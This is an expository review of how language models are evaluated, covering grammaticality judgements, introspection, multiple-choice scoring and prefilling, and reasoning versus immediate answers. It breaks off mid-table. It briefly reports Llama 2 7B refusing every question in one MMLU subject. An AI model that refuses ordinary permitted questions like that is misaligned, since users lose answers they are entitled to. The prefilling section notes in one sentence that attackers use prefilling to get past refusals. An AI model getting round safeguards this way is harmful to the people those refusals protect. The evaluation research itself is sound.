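In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They asked about each of 80 sentences ten times. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half were grammatical. The models were 57.2% accurate overall and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time.

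| Model | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns follow from the first two because half the sentences were grammatical. Each model said "yes" more often to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, by 11 to 18 percentage points. This looks like a weak signal combined with a misplaced threshold for saying "yes". Written answers don't show how far each judgement was from the threshold, so we can't calculate from these data how much accuracy a better threshold would have recovered.

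The models also changed their answer to a repeated sentence about one time in five. Dentella and colleagues used the services' default settings, so random sampling may explain some of these changes. Taking each model's most frequent answer to a sentence did not solve the problem, and raised the share of "yes" answers to 85%. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences did much better on the ungrammatical ones, gave more consistent answers, and improved with repetition.

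Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows grammar. For each sentence, they wrote a second one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested (a minimal pair), and compared the probabilities of the two. The davinci models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People also did badly on centre embedding, with 47.1% accuracy. The difference in probability within a pair also predicted how many people had accepted the sentence, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude.

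They then repeated the prompted test with the exact wording people had seen, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model but text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, but both davinci models stayed near chance. Since text-davinci-003 remained inaccurate without the bias, the bias cannot have been its only problem.

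Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the re-test had changed the task, because people had judged single sentences while the models only had to rank two. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The best cut-off they found in the re-test's own data gave 60% accuracy for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same as the original prompted scores. They also pointed out that fewer than half of the sentences came from the original study, and that the re-test had counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct "C".

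### Why pairs work when a single cut-off fails

A probable sentence may be grammatical, or it may simply say something that people often say. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turn this observation into a model of how sentences arise. A speaker has a message m and expresses it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is then:

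P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. Suppose errors occur with a small probability ε, and K different errors are possible at each step. Ignoring unlikely readings, a grammatical sentence has a probability of about (1 − ε) × P(m), and a version with one error has about (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m). Subtracting the logarithms gives:

log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log(K/ε)

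The message term cancels, so the comparison isolates grammar. If the two sentences express different messages, the difference log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) is added to the right-hand side and can outweigh the grammatical part. Suppose an error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable. If a grammatical sentence has a message ten thousand times rarer than that of the sentence with the error, it will still be ten times less probable. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

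The theory predicts Leivada and colleagues' finding that a probability cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When they pooled the English sentences without regard to pairing, the AUC never exceeded 0.75 for GPT-2 or Llama-3-70B, even after corrections for length and word frequency. On matched pairs, the same models were right about 80% of the time. Both figures measure how often the grammatical sentence scores higher, but the AUC includes comparisons between unrelated sentences.

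This answers the argument that a failed cut-off shows a lack of grammatical knowledge. It doesn't answer Leivada and colleagues' second objection, that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. The theory explains why probability alone isn't enough to judge a single sentence. A model would need some other way to separate grammar from message, and matched pairs can't show whether it has one.

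### A fair comparison with people

The prompted test measures whether a model gives correct explicit judgements when asked, which matters to a user who wants a text checked. The paired test measures whether the probabilities a model learned in training are higher for grammatical forms when the message is held constant. Because the tests measure different things, neither result refutes the other. Only the prompted test was also given to people.

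People and models should at least face the same sentences and the same permitted answers. In the original study, people pressed one of two keys while models replied freely. If models rank pairs of sentences, people should rank the same pairs. Participants in the original study were not quite judging sentences in isolation, because each saw five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences of a single type, ten times each, and could compare the two kinds. The researchers also excluded 14 people who failed attention checks, but did not screen the models' answers in a similar way.

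The answer key also needs scrutiny. It lists "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type. Some participants consistently accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun, which is normal for many speakers. Hu and colleagues argue that such answers reflect real variation in English, so a model that agrees with these speakers should not lose marks.

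Later models have narrowed the gap even when tested by prompting, the first group's method. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, tested ChatGPT-4 on four of the harder phenomena in September 2023. It scored 80%, compared with 76% for people. It was right on 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which implies about two-thirds of the ungrammatical ones, and it changed its answer slightly more often than people did (12.5% against 9.6%). The sentences had been online for months, so the model may have met them in training. Dentella and colleagues still prefer prompting because they regard an answer as linguistic behaviour, whereas probabilities are numbers that researchers have to interpret.

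### Whether models can report their own linguistic knowledge

The choice of method would matter less if prompted answers reflected a model's probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether they do in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. They measured each model's preference within 1,048 minimal pairs, using both the probabilities of the sentences and the model's answers to eight prompts.

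Both methods scored above chance, but they agreed poorly with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raw agreement would have been misleading, because two methods that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items even if their errors are unrelated.

Poor agreement alone does not rule out self-knowledge, so Song and colleagues also tested whether model A's prompted answers match A's own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model B. Some of their models differed only in the random seed used in training. If A had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match B's, but they did not. Answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, and being the same model added nothing beyond that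 similarity. A second experiment on choosing the next word, which included strings of random words with no right answer, gave the same result.

Binder and colleagues had earlier found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. But the researchers had fine-tuned the models to do this, and had not compared each one with a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might behave differently.

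Their accuracy results also limit how far Hu and Levy's finding applies to newer models. Direct probabilities gave higher accuracy than prompts in models with fewer than 70 billion weights, but prompts did better in models with 70 billion or more.

A study of another kind of judgement weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested open models on stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while its owner is away. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places where the owner might think the object is. For 21 instruction-tuned models, they tried both a plain sentence to complete and a question in the model's usual chat format. Average accuracy was 59.4% with completion and 62% with the question. The best models did no better with the question, and no model matched the human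 score of 82.7%. The models come from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Developers of those newer systems seldom release the probabilities that the direct method needs.

### From a difference in scores to a claim about ability

Hu and Levy propose that the probabilities a model assigns to strings represent its competence, and that its answers to prompts represent its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this distinction for language models, arguing that extra time and resources do not help a model recover from an error the way they help a person. Hu and Levy reply that examples in the prompt, or reasoning written before the answer, often correct a model's errors.

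Their proposal fits small models better than large ones. In the largest models, prompted answers are more accurate than string probabilities, which should not happen if the answers were only an imperfect report of those probabilities. Song and colleagues conclude that prompted knowledge of grammar is real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses to assign probabilities to sentences. Evaluators therefore cannot treat either score as a distorted version of the other.

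A high score on well-matched pairs is good evidence that a model distinguishes those grammatical forms, even if it fails when asked about them. The score does not explain the failure, which may occur because the model misinterpreted the question, was biased towards one answer or failed to map the distinction onto the answer words. The two methods also produce different hidden states, so a distinction available after the bare sentence may be missing when the model has to answer the question. Testing for this requires measuring the margin, or training a probe, at the answer position in the prompted version.

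The direct method also works only for abilities that affect the probability of ordinary text. Hu and Levy give the example of asking which of two sentences is more plausible in meaning but less well formed. Simply comparing the two sentences' probabilities can't answer that question, because each probability reflects both meaning and form.

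## Option probabilities and written answers in multiple-choice tests

In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator must choose a way to tell which option the model picked. One question in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test covering 57 subjects, is how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer is "A. via protein transporters called GLUT4". The evaluator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters (letter scoring) or to the four full answers (text scoring), or look for an answer in the model's written reply.

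### Three MMLU scores for the same models

Users of a public ranking of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the scoring software. MMLU's original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. Stanford's HELM software checked the letter the model wrote. The ranking used EleutherAI's Harness, which at the time compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text. Hugging Face ran all three on the same models.

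| Model | Letter probabilities (original code) | Written letter (HELM) | Full answer text (Harness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B came first under two of the methods, but Falcon-40B scored higher under text scoring. GPT-NeoX-20B was near chance when scored on letters and eight points above chance when scored on full answers, similar to what Biderman and colleagues found on ARC Challenge. Letter scoring requires a model to connect each letter with the answer beside it, and weaker models may fail at that even when they have some idea of the answer. The prompts also differed slightly between the three programs, so the read-out may not explain all of the differences in scores.

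The first two columns agree closely, presumably because each prompt contained five solved questions ending in a letter, which taught the models to reply with one. Without such examples, the two methods can give different results. In a made-up example from Hugging Face, the right letter is the most probable of the four, but the word "Zygote" is more probable than any of them. Letter scoring here gives the model a point for an answer it would not have written.

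In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) scored 25 models on the answer letters the models wrote, because services such as Claude 3's did not provide token probabilities. Claude 3 replied in full sentences despite the solved examples in the prompt, so they added an instruction to answer with a single letter only. Their scores differed from the developers' own by up to five percentage points, but the developers had often used different prompts as well.

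### Different wordings of the same answer

Text scoring can penalise a correct answer for being unusually worded. In an example from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), a model must choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water: "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" or "puddle". The model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option, leaving so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" can get the highest score. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition, because different strings for the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability.

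Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:":

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic phrase)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0004 after the question and 0.000001 after the generic phrase, while "puddle" has 0.001 and 0.0001. "Puddle" has the higher raw probability after the question. The corrected score is how many times more probable an answer is after the question than after the generic phrase, which is 400 for "whirlpool bath" and 10 for "puddle".

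On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the largest GPT-3 model scored 33.2% with raw probabilities, 43.8% with a correction for length, and 58.0% with a correction for how probable each answer is on its own. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a short passage, the same three methods gave 57.6%, 77.2% and 53.5%. Many of HellaSwag's wrong endings are strange in themselves, so correcting for how probable an ending is on its own removes a useful clue.

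Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition between wordings was the cause by reversing a set of questions about causes and effects. They compared how probable "the bar closed" was after each possible reason, instead of how probable each reason was after "The bar closed because". Every option was then scored on the same string, so wordings could not compete. In the original form, "it was 3:30AM" had a log-probability about 4 lower than "it was 3 AM", although either is a good reason for a bar to close. In the reversed form, the two reasons scored almost the same.

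However, reversing the questions did not always help. One GPT-2 model improved from 69.0% to 73.0%, but the largest GPT-3 model fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Its corrected score on the original questions was 89.2%. Competition between wordings is real, but it probably does not explain all of the correction's benefit.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted strings cannot change which option is chosen if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 and all unlisted strings together have 0.15, adding the full 0.15 to the second option would raise it only to 0.45.

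### Preferences for certain labels and letters

When the permitted answers are fixed labels, a model may favour one of them regardless of the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed GPT-3 two film reviews, one labelled "Negative" and one "Positive", and then asked it to label the text "N/A". It gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although the text contained no opinion. Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label for a input with no content, such as "N/A". If a real review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative".

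This subtracts log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, from every logit margin, which estimates the threshold offset without labelled examples. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The offset also helps explain why few-shot results are so unstable. GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, as well as words common in its training data. After three positive examples and one negative, in that order, a small GPT-3 model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. Reordering one set of four examples changed its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

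Models can also favor some option letters over others. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) sampled MMLU questions whose right answers were spread evenly across the letters. LLaMA-30B chose A for 34.6% of them and D for 15.8%. Its accuracy on the full test was 53.1%, but it rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every right answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D. Accuracy also depended on the letter when models wrote their answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored on the first token it wrote, accuracy ranged from 60.9% with the right answers at D to 74.2% with them at C.

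A model might be biased toward an option's letter or its position in the list. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, barely changed how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance varied across them. Removing the letters and asking for the option's text almost eliminated this variation, so its bias was mainly toward letters. Some other models were also biased toward particular positions.

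Zheng and colleagues correct for the preference by assuming that the probability of a letter is proportional to a general preference for that letter multiplied by a preference for the content it labels. Suppose a question has two options, Rome and Milan. With Rome as A, the model gives A odds of 9 to 1 over B. With Milan as A, the odds are 1 to 1. The letter preference helps A both times, while the content preference helps it once and hurts it once:

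letter preference × content preference = 9

letter preference / content preference = 1

Both preferences are therefore 3 to 1, and the model favours Rome once the letter effect is removed. The method needs no answer key. It estimates the letter preference by rearranging the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and applies that estimate to the rest.

The space before the answer letter also affects the result. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a leading space. An evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:" and score the tokens that include the space, or add the space to the prompt and score the bare letters. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these choices in 15 open models. On MMLU, scoring the tokens with the space always gave higher accuracy. The gain was at most 2.5 percentage points, but it moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at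 the top of the ranking. On HellaSwag, Qwen gained more than 11 points. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the difference on MMLU shrank to half a point.

### First tokens that disagree with the written answer

Letter scoring uses the probabilities before the model has written anything, but instruction-tuned models often start with a word such as "Sure" or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had six such models write replies to MMLU questions and compared the answer in each reply with the letter that had the highest first-token probability.

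| Model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first-token letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Written answers were more accurate than answers read from option probabilities in all six models. The two methods disagreed more often than the difference in accuracy suggests. For Llama 2 7B, they gave different answers to half the questions, though their scores were only six points apart. On survey questions about public issues, which have no correct answer, the model's disagreement rate reached 66.2%.

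Asking more firmly for a letter usually reduced the disagreement between the most probable first letter and the written answer, but didn't remove it. Adding a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" to the prompt increased it for most models. With that sample, Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

Refusals can push the written score below the letter score. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers failed completely, while letter scoring still produced an accuracy figure. Extracting the answer from the written text can also fail. On the survey replies, simple string matching found the right category for 55%, compared with 99% for a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled replies.

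A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust than first-token answers when the researchers altered the questions, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens matched its written answers, where the two methods were about equally robust. In *MORABLES*, a test of whether models can identify the morals of fables, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) found that letter probabilities and written letters gave equivalent results for the open models they tested.

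Letter scoring remains in use partly because it always returns a valid answer. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, chose it for Qwen3.5 models because extracting answers from free text is sensitive to formatting and wordiness. They asked each model to choose a wrong option. On one reading test, the smallest model still chose the right option for 95.7% of the questions it had answered correctly under normal instructions, compared with 4.2% for the largest. A model can therefore score highly without following the instructions in the prompt.

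### Supplying the start of the answer

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tried to get the model to put its answer letter where the evaluator reads it. They began the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then scored the next token. Attackers use the same technique, called prefilling, to get past a model's refusals. Prefilling also reduces a subtler error, in which the first token is "A" only because the model is about to write a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C".

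Without prefilling, Llama 3.1 8B's most probable next token was one of the option letters on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Prefilling raised this to 99.3%, and accuracy under letter scoring rose from 63.1% to 68.4%. Across 14 tests, the average gain ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B, although individual scores sometimes fell. Telling the model in the prompt to reply only with a listed option was less reliable. On MMLU, this raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 33.9% to 70.2%, close to the 72.1% it reached with prefilling, but lowered Ministral 8B's from 62.1% to 57.0%.

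On SciQ, another set of science questions, a letter was Llama's most probable token only 2.4% of the time without prefilling, yet scoring the letters by their relative probabilities still gave 97.1% accuracy. The ranking of the permitted answers can therefore be accurate even when their probabilities are low and the model would write something else.

### A forecast read at the wrong position

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied a case where the ranking did become useless. A model writes a note of at most 32 words about a passage, then answers a four-option question about the passage using only the note. Finally, it sees the note and the question and forecasts how many of 100 readers with that note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90.

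The forecasting prompt quotes the whole question, including its last line, "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D," and then asks for a forecast. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 as its next token, and the five forecast numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When allowed to continue, it wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. The model had answered the quoted question before giving its forecast, but the evaluator's software read the forecast from the position of the first answer.

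The software still returned a forecast, because it rescales the probabilities of the five numbers to add up to one and takes their weighted average. If 70 has a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹² and 50 has 1 × 10⁻¹², rescaling turns them into 80% and 20%, and the forecast is 66. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the same result. What the rescaling hides is the option mass:

option mass = Σ P(t | prompt)

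The sum runs over the distinct first tokens t of the permitted answers, read as continuations of the actual prompt, so a token shared by several answers counts only once. Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. They measured the sum on 64 questions per model and also recorded how often an answer letter was the most probable next token.

| Model | Median option mass | Letter ranked first | Letter ranked first, quoted instruction deleted | Median option mass with prefilling |
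|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 98% | 0% | 0.999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 95% | 0% | 0.9995 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% | 0% | 0.99999 |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 98% | 50% | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% | 2% | 0.99 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 72% | 2% | 0.89 |

The deletion test, in the fourth column, removes only the quoted line that asks for a letter. Without that line, the Qwen3 models never ranked a letter first. With the line kept and the list of choices deleted, they still ranked a letter first on 67% to 89% of questions. Phi-3 stopped ranking a letter first only when both the line and the list were deleted. Qwen3-4B ranked a letter first on 58 of 60 questions whose notes were about an unrelated passage, so the models were not simply copying an answer from the note.

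Mistral had a second fault, which it shared with a seventh model, Falcon-7B. Their chat formatting left out the space before the reply, so the most probable token was often a space. With the space added, Mistral's most probable token was a letter on only one question in 64.

For the prefilling test, Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about " and read the next token. They checked the forecasts for 240 passages against whether the reader had answered correctly. The average AUC of the three Qwen3 models rose from 0.4929, no better than guessing, to 0.6152. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.045 to 0.199. Llama 3 8B's AUC rose from 0.523 to 0.604. The permitted answers and the rescaling were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from reading the model at a different point in its reply.

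The repaired forecasts were still poor. Their average Brier score in the Qwen3 models fell from 0.475 to 0.254, but a constant forecast of 50% scores slightly better, at 0.250. Across the four models, the number that the model eventually wrote after answering the question had an AUC 0.077 lower than the forecast obtained with prefilling, because the written forecasts hardly varied. Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, while its option probabilities after the prefilled words retained some information about which readers would succeed.

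A high total probability on the answer options did not guarantee a good forecast. Deleting the quoted instruction also returned nearly all the probability to the five numbers in the Qwen3 models, but across the four models it gave an AUC 0.049 lower than prefilling did.

### The same fault in P(True)

P(True) also quotes a question, but asks whether a proposed answer is correct. Guo and colleagues tested the version in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring models' uncertainty. Its prompt offers the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", but the software measures the probability of the word "True". On MMLU, the Qwen3 models usually put a letter answering the quoted question first. On TriviaQA, whose questions have no lettered options, they usually began with "(A" or "(B", following the prompt's format.

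The table gives the average AUC of the three Qwen3 models for separating their right answers from their wrong ones, on 500 questions from each test.

| What the evaluator scores | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| "True" alone, the library's default | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" relative to "False", same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" relative to "(B", same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "A" relative to "B", after prefilling "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |
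| "True" alone, with the quoted instruction deleted | 0.587 | 0.731 |

The default fails because the probability of "True" is the combined probability of "True" and "False" multiplied by the share of that total that belongs to "True". Only the share reflects the model's judgement of the answer. The combined probability mostly reflects how strongly the model was inclined to write something else. In Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the share alone had an AUC of 0.674, but the combined probability tended to be lower when the answer was right, which reduced the product's AUC to 0.423.

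Comparing "True" with "False" worked even though their median combined probability on MMLU was below one in a billion. The same rescaling had failed for the forecasts. A low combined probability is therefore a sign of a possible fault, and only comparing the scores with known outcomes can show whether they are still useful. Prefilling does not always help either. Llama 3 8B's AUC on MMLU was 0.659 with the default and 0.597 with prefilling, though the difference was within the margin of error.

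Other evaluation software has the same design. In some OpenCompass set-ups, one model grades another's answer by replying A for correct or B for incorrect, after a prompt that quotes the lettered question. Guo and colleagues ran one of these with Llama 3 8B as the grader and compared 500 graded answers under two arrangements of the options. The grader gave the wrong verdict 44 times when that verdict had the same letter as the question's right option, but only once when the right option was C or D. Ordinary multiple-choice tests avoid this fault. None of the 8,412 fixed-option tasks in a 2026 version of EleutherAI's Harness quoted a question with its own answer instruction before asking something else.

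Guo and colleagues recommend six checks before using a score based on permitted answers:

1. Measure the option mass at the position where the software reads the score.
2. Find the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. A letter where the prompt asked for a number suggests that the model is answering a quoted question.
3. Let the model continue writing from that position and read what it writes.
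4. Check that the permitted answers begin with different tokens in the actual prompt. If all of them start with the same space token, their option mass can be close to 1 without showing which answer the model prefers.
5. Inspect the last characters of the prompt after chat formatting, and test whether a space is missing.
6. Prefill the start of the answer, repeat the other checks, and test again whether the score predicts what it should.

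The checks cannot be conclusive for commercial models that return only text. The forecasting results also come mainly from small open models and one style of prompt.

### Choosing an option without knowing the answer

Multiple choice can also make a model look more capable than it is. If a model knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will average 40% + 60%/4 = 55%. If it can also rule out two options on every question it doesn't know, it will average 70%. Ruling out options may require some knowledge, but less than producing the answer would.

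The options can also contain clues that have nothing to do with the question. Holtzman and colleagues measured how well GPT-3 did when they replaced each question with a generic phrase and took the most probable option. The largest model scored 43.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. On OpenBookQA it scored 10.6%, well below chance, presumably because the correct answers there are less common phrases. This method can detect only one kind of clue, so a chance-level score does not show that a test is free of others.

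Marcuzzo and colleagues tried to write wrong options that would attract a model relying on superficial matching. Each of their 709 fables came with the original moral and four alternatives, some of which mentioned the characters' traits. They also turned each moral into a separate true-or-false question, and in another version replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options". Changing the framing led even the best models to contradict their own answers in about 20% of cases. The models may therefore have chosen some correct morals only because they looked better than the other options. A bias towards "true" could also produce contradictions, so the 20% does not measure how much the original scores overstated the models' understanding.

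In answer matching, the model sees the question without any options and writes an answer, and a second model judges whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak et al., 2025) reports that models can often pick the right option on popular tests without seeing the question. The paper also compares several evaluation methods with human grading on two harder tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as they agreed with one another, even when a small model did the matching, while multiple choice agreed poorly. Several models also changed places in the rankings under answer matching.

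Removing the options from a multiple-choice test suits questions that have a definite answer without them. A question that asks "which of the following" has to be rewritten or dropped, which changes what the test covers. A model that scores well with the options and badly without them may have used clues in the options, or it may recognise a right answer that it cannot produce. Running the test with the options but without the questions helps distinguish these explanations, because a model that still beats chance must be getting some of its marks from the options alone.

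## Answering at once and reasoning in writing first

A model that gives its answer in the first token must do all its computation before it writes anything. In mathematics, answering immediately can hide much of what the model is able to do. In some other tasks, mainly predictions about people, asking the model to write its reasons first has made its answers worse.

### What written steps add

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which each layer can work on every position in the text at the same time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares the layers to the stages of a parallel circuit. A longer question therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces the first token of its answer.

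Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that writing before answering lets a transformer solve more problems. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows polynomially with the size of the input. If the transformer can write T tokens first, then for any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, some setting of the transformer's weights solves it too. The transformer can write down the output of one gate at a time and look back at earlier outputs.

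Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times, and the model must say where each cup ends up. No transformer of this kind can answer correctly at once for sequences of every length. But if it writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, every step is easy, and the number of tokens it needs grows in proportion to the number of shuffles. Li and colleagues also show that if the chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, these transformers still can't solve problems outside AC⁰. A chain of polynomial length lets them solve any problem in P/poly, the class discussed earlier in connection with SAT.

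They then trained small transformers on four tasks. The first, adding numbers and taking the remainder, can be done by a parallel circuit, and the transformers needed very few layers for it even without a chain of thought. The other three were composing permutations (the cup problem), repeated squaring and working out the output of a circuit. Transformers with a chain of thought needed only a few layers for these, while those without one needed many or failed.

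The theorem concerns inputs of any length and weights that exist in principle. It doesn't show that ordinary training finds those weights, or that a large model will fail on a short problem. How much a particular model loses by answering immediately has to be measured.

### Models that have to answer immediately

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured this loss on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems. The prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to answer with a number and no explanation. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:". Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% of the problems right this way and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so an evaluator who saw only the immediate answers would have missed about half the problems it could solve.

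Immediate answers can also overstate a model's ability. Greenblatt first tried older, widely published competition problems, and Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of them without reasoning. It did at least as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

Greenblatt then gave the models extra tokens that contained no reasoning. Some prompts repeated the problem, and others added filler after it, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows accuracy on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations.

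| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated ten times | Problem followed by counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |

On the competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.0%, and meaningless Latin text did as well. According to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, filler can help because the network can compute something useful in the hidden states at the filler positions, and the answer token can draw on those states. The filler has to come after the problem for this to work.

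Filler adds computation in parallel, but the number of layers in the network still limits how many sequential steps the model can take between the problem and the answer. Written reasoning allows more steps. This may be why filler recovered only about 6 of the 45 points that Opus 4.5 lost by answering immediately, though models may also have little training in using filler.

A token's hidden states can draw only on earlier text, so a model that reads a list before the question processes the list without knowing what to look for. Repeating the prompt also helps because the model can process the list again after reading the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave models 50 names and asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97% when the whole prompt appeared twice. Across seven models tested in early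 2025, repetition gave a statistically significant gain in 47 of 70 comparisons and a loss in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made a significant difference in only 6 of 28 comparisons, five of them gains. Models often begin their reasoning by restating the request, which has much the same effect as repeating the prompt.

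### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many current models have a setting that switches a separate reasoning passage on or off. The report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a pair of open Chinese models, includes results with this passage on and off. The smaller model is called Flash and the larger is called Pro.

| Test | Flash, off | Flash, maximum | Pro, off | Pro, maximum |
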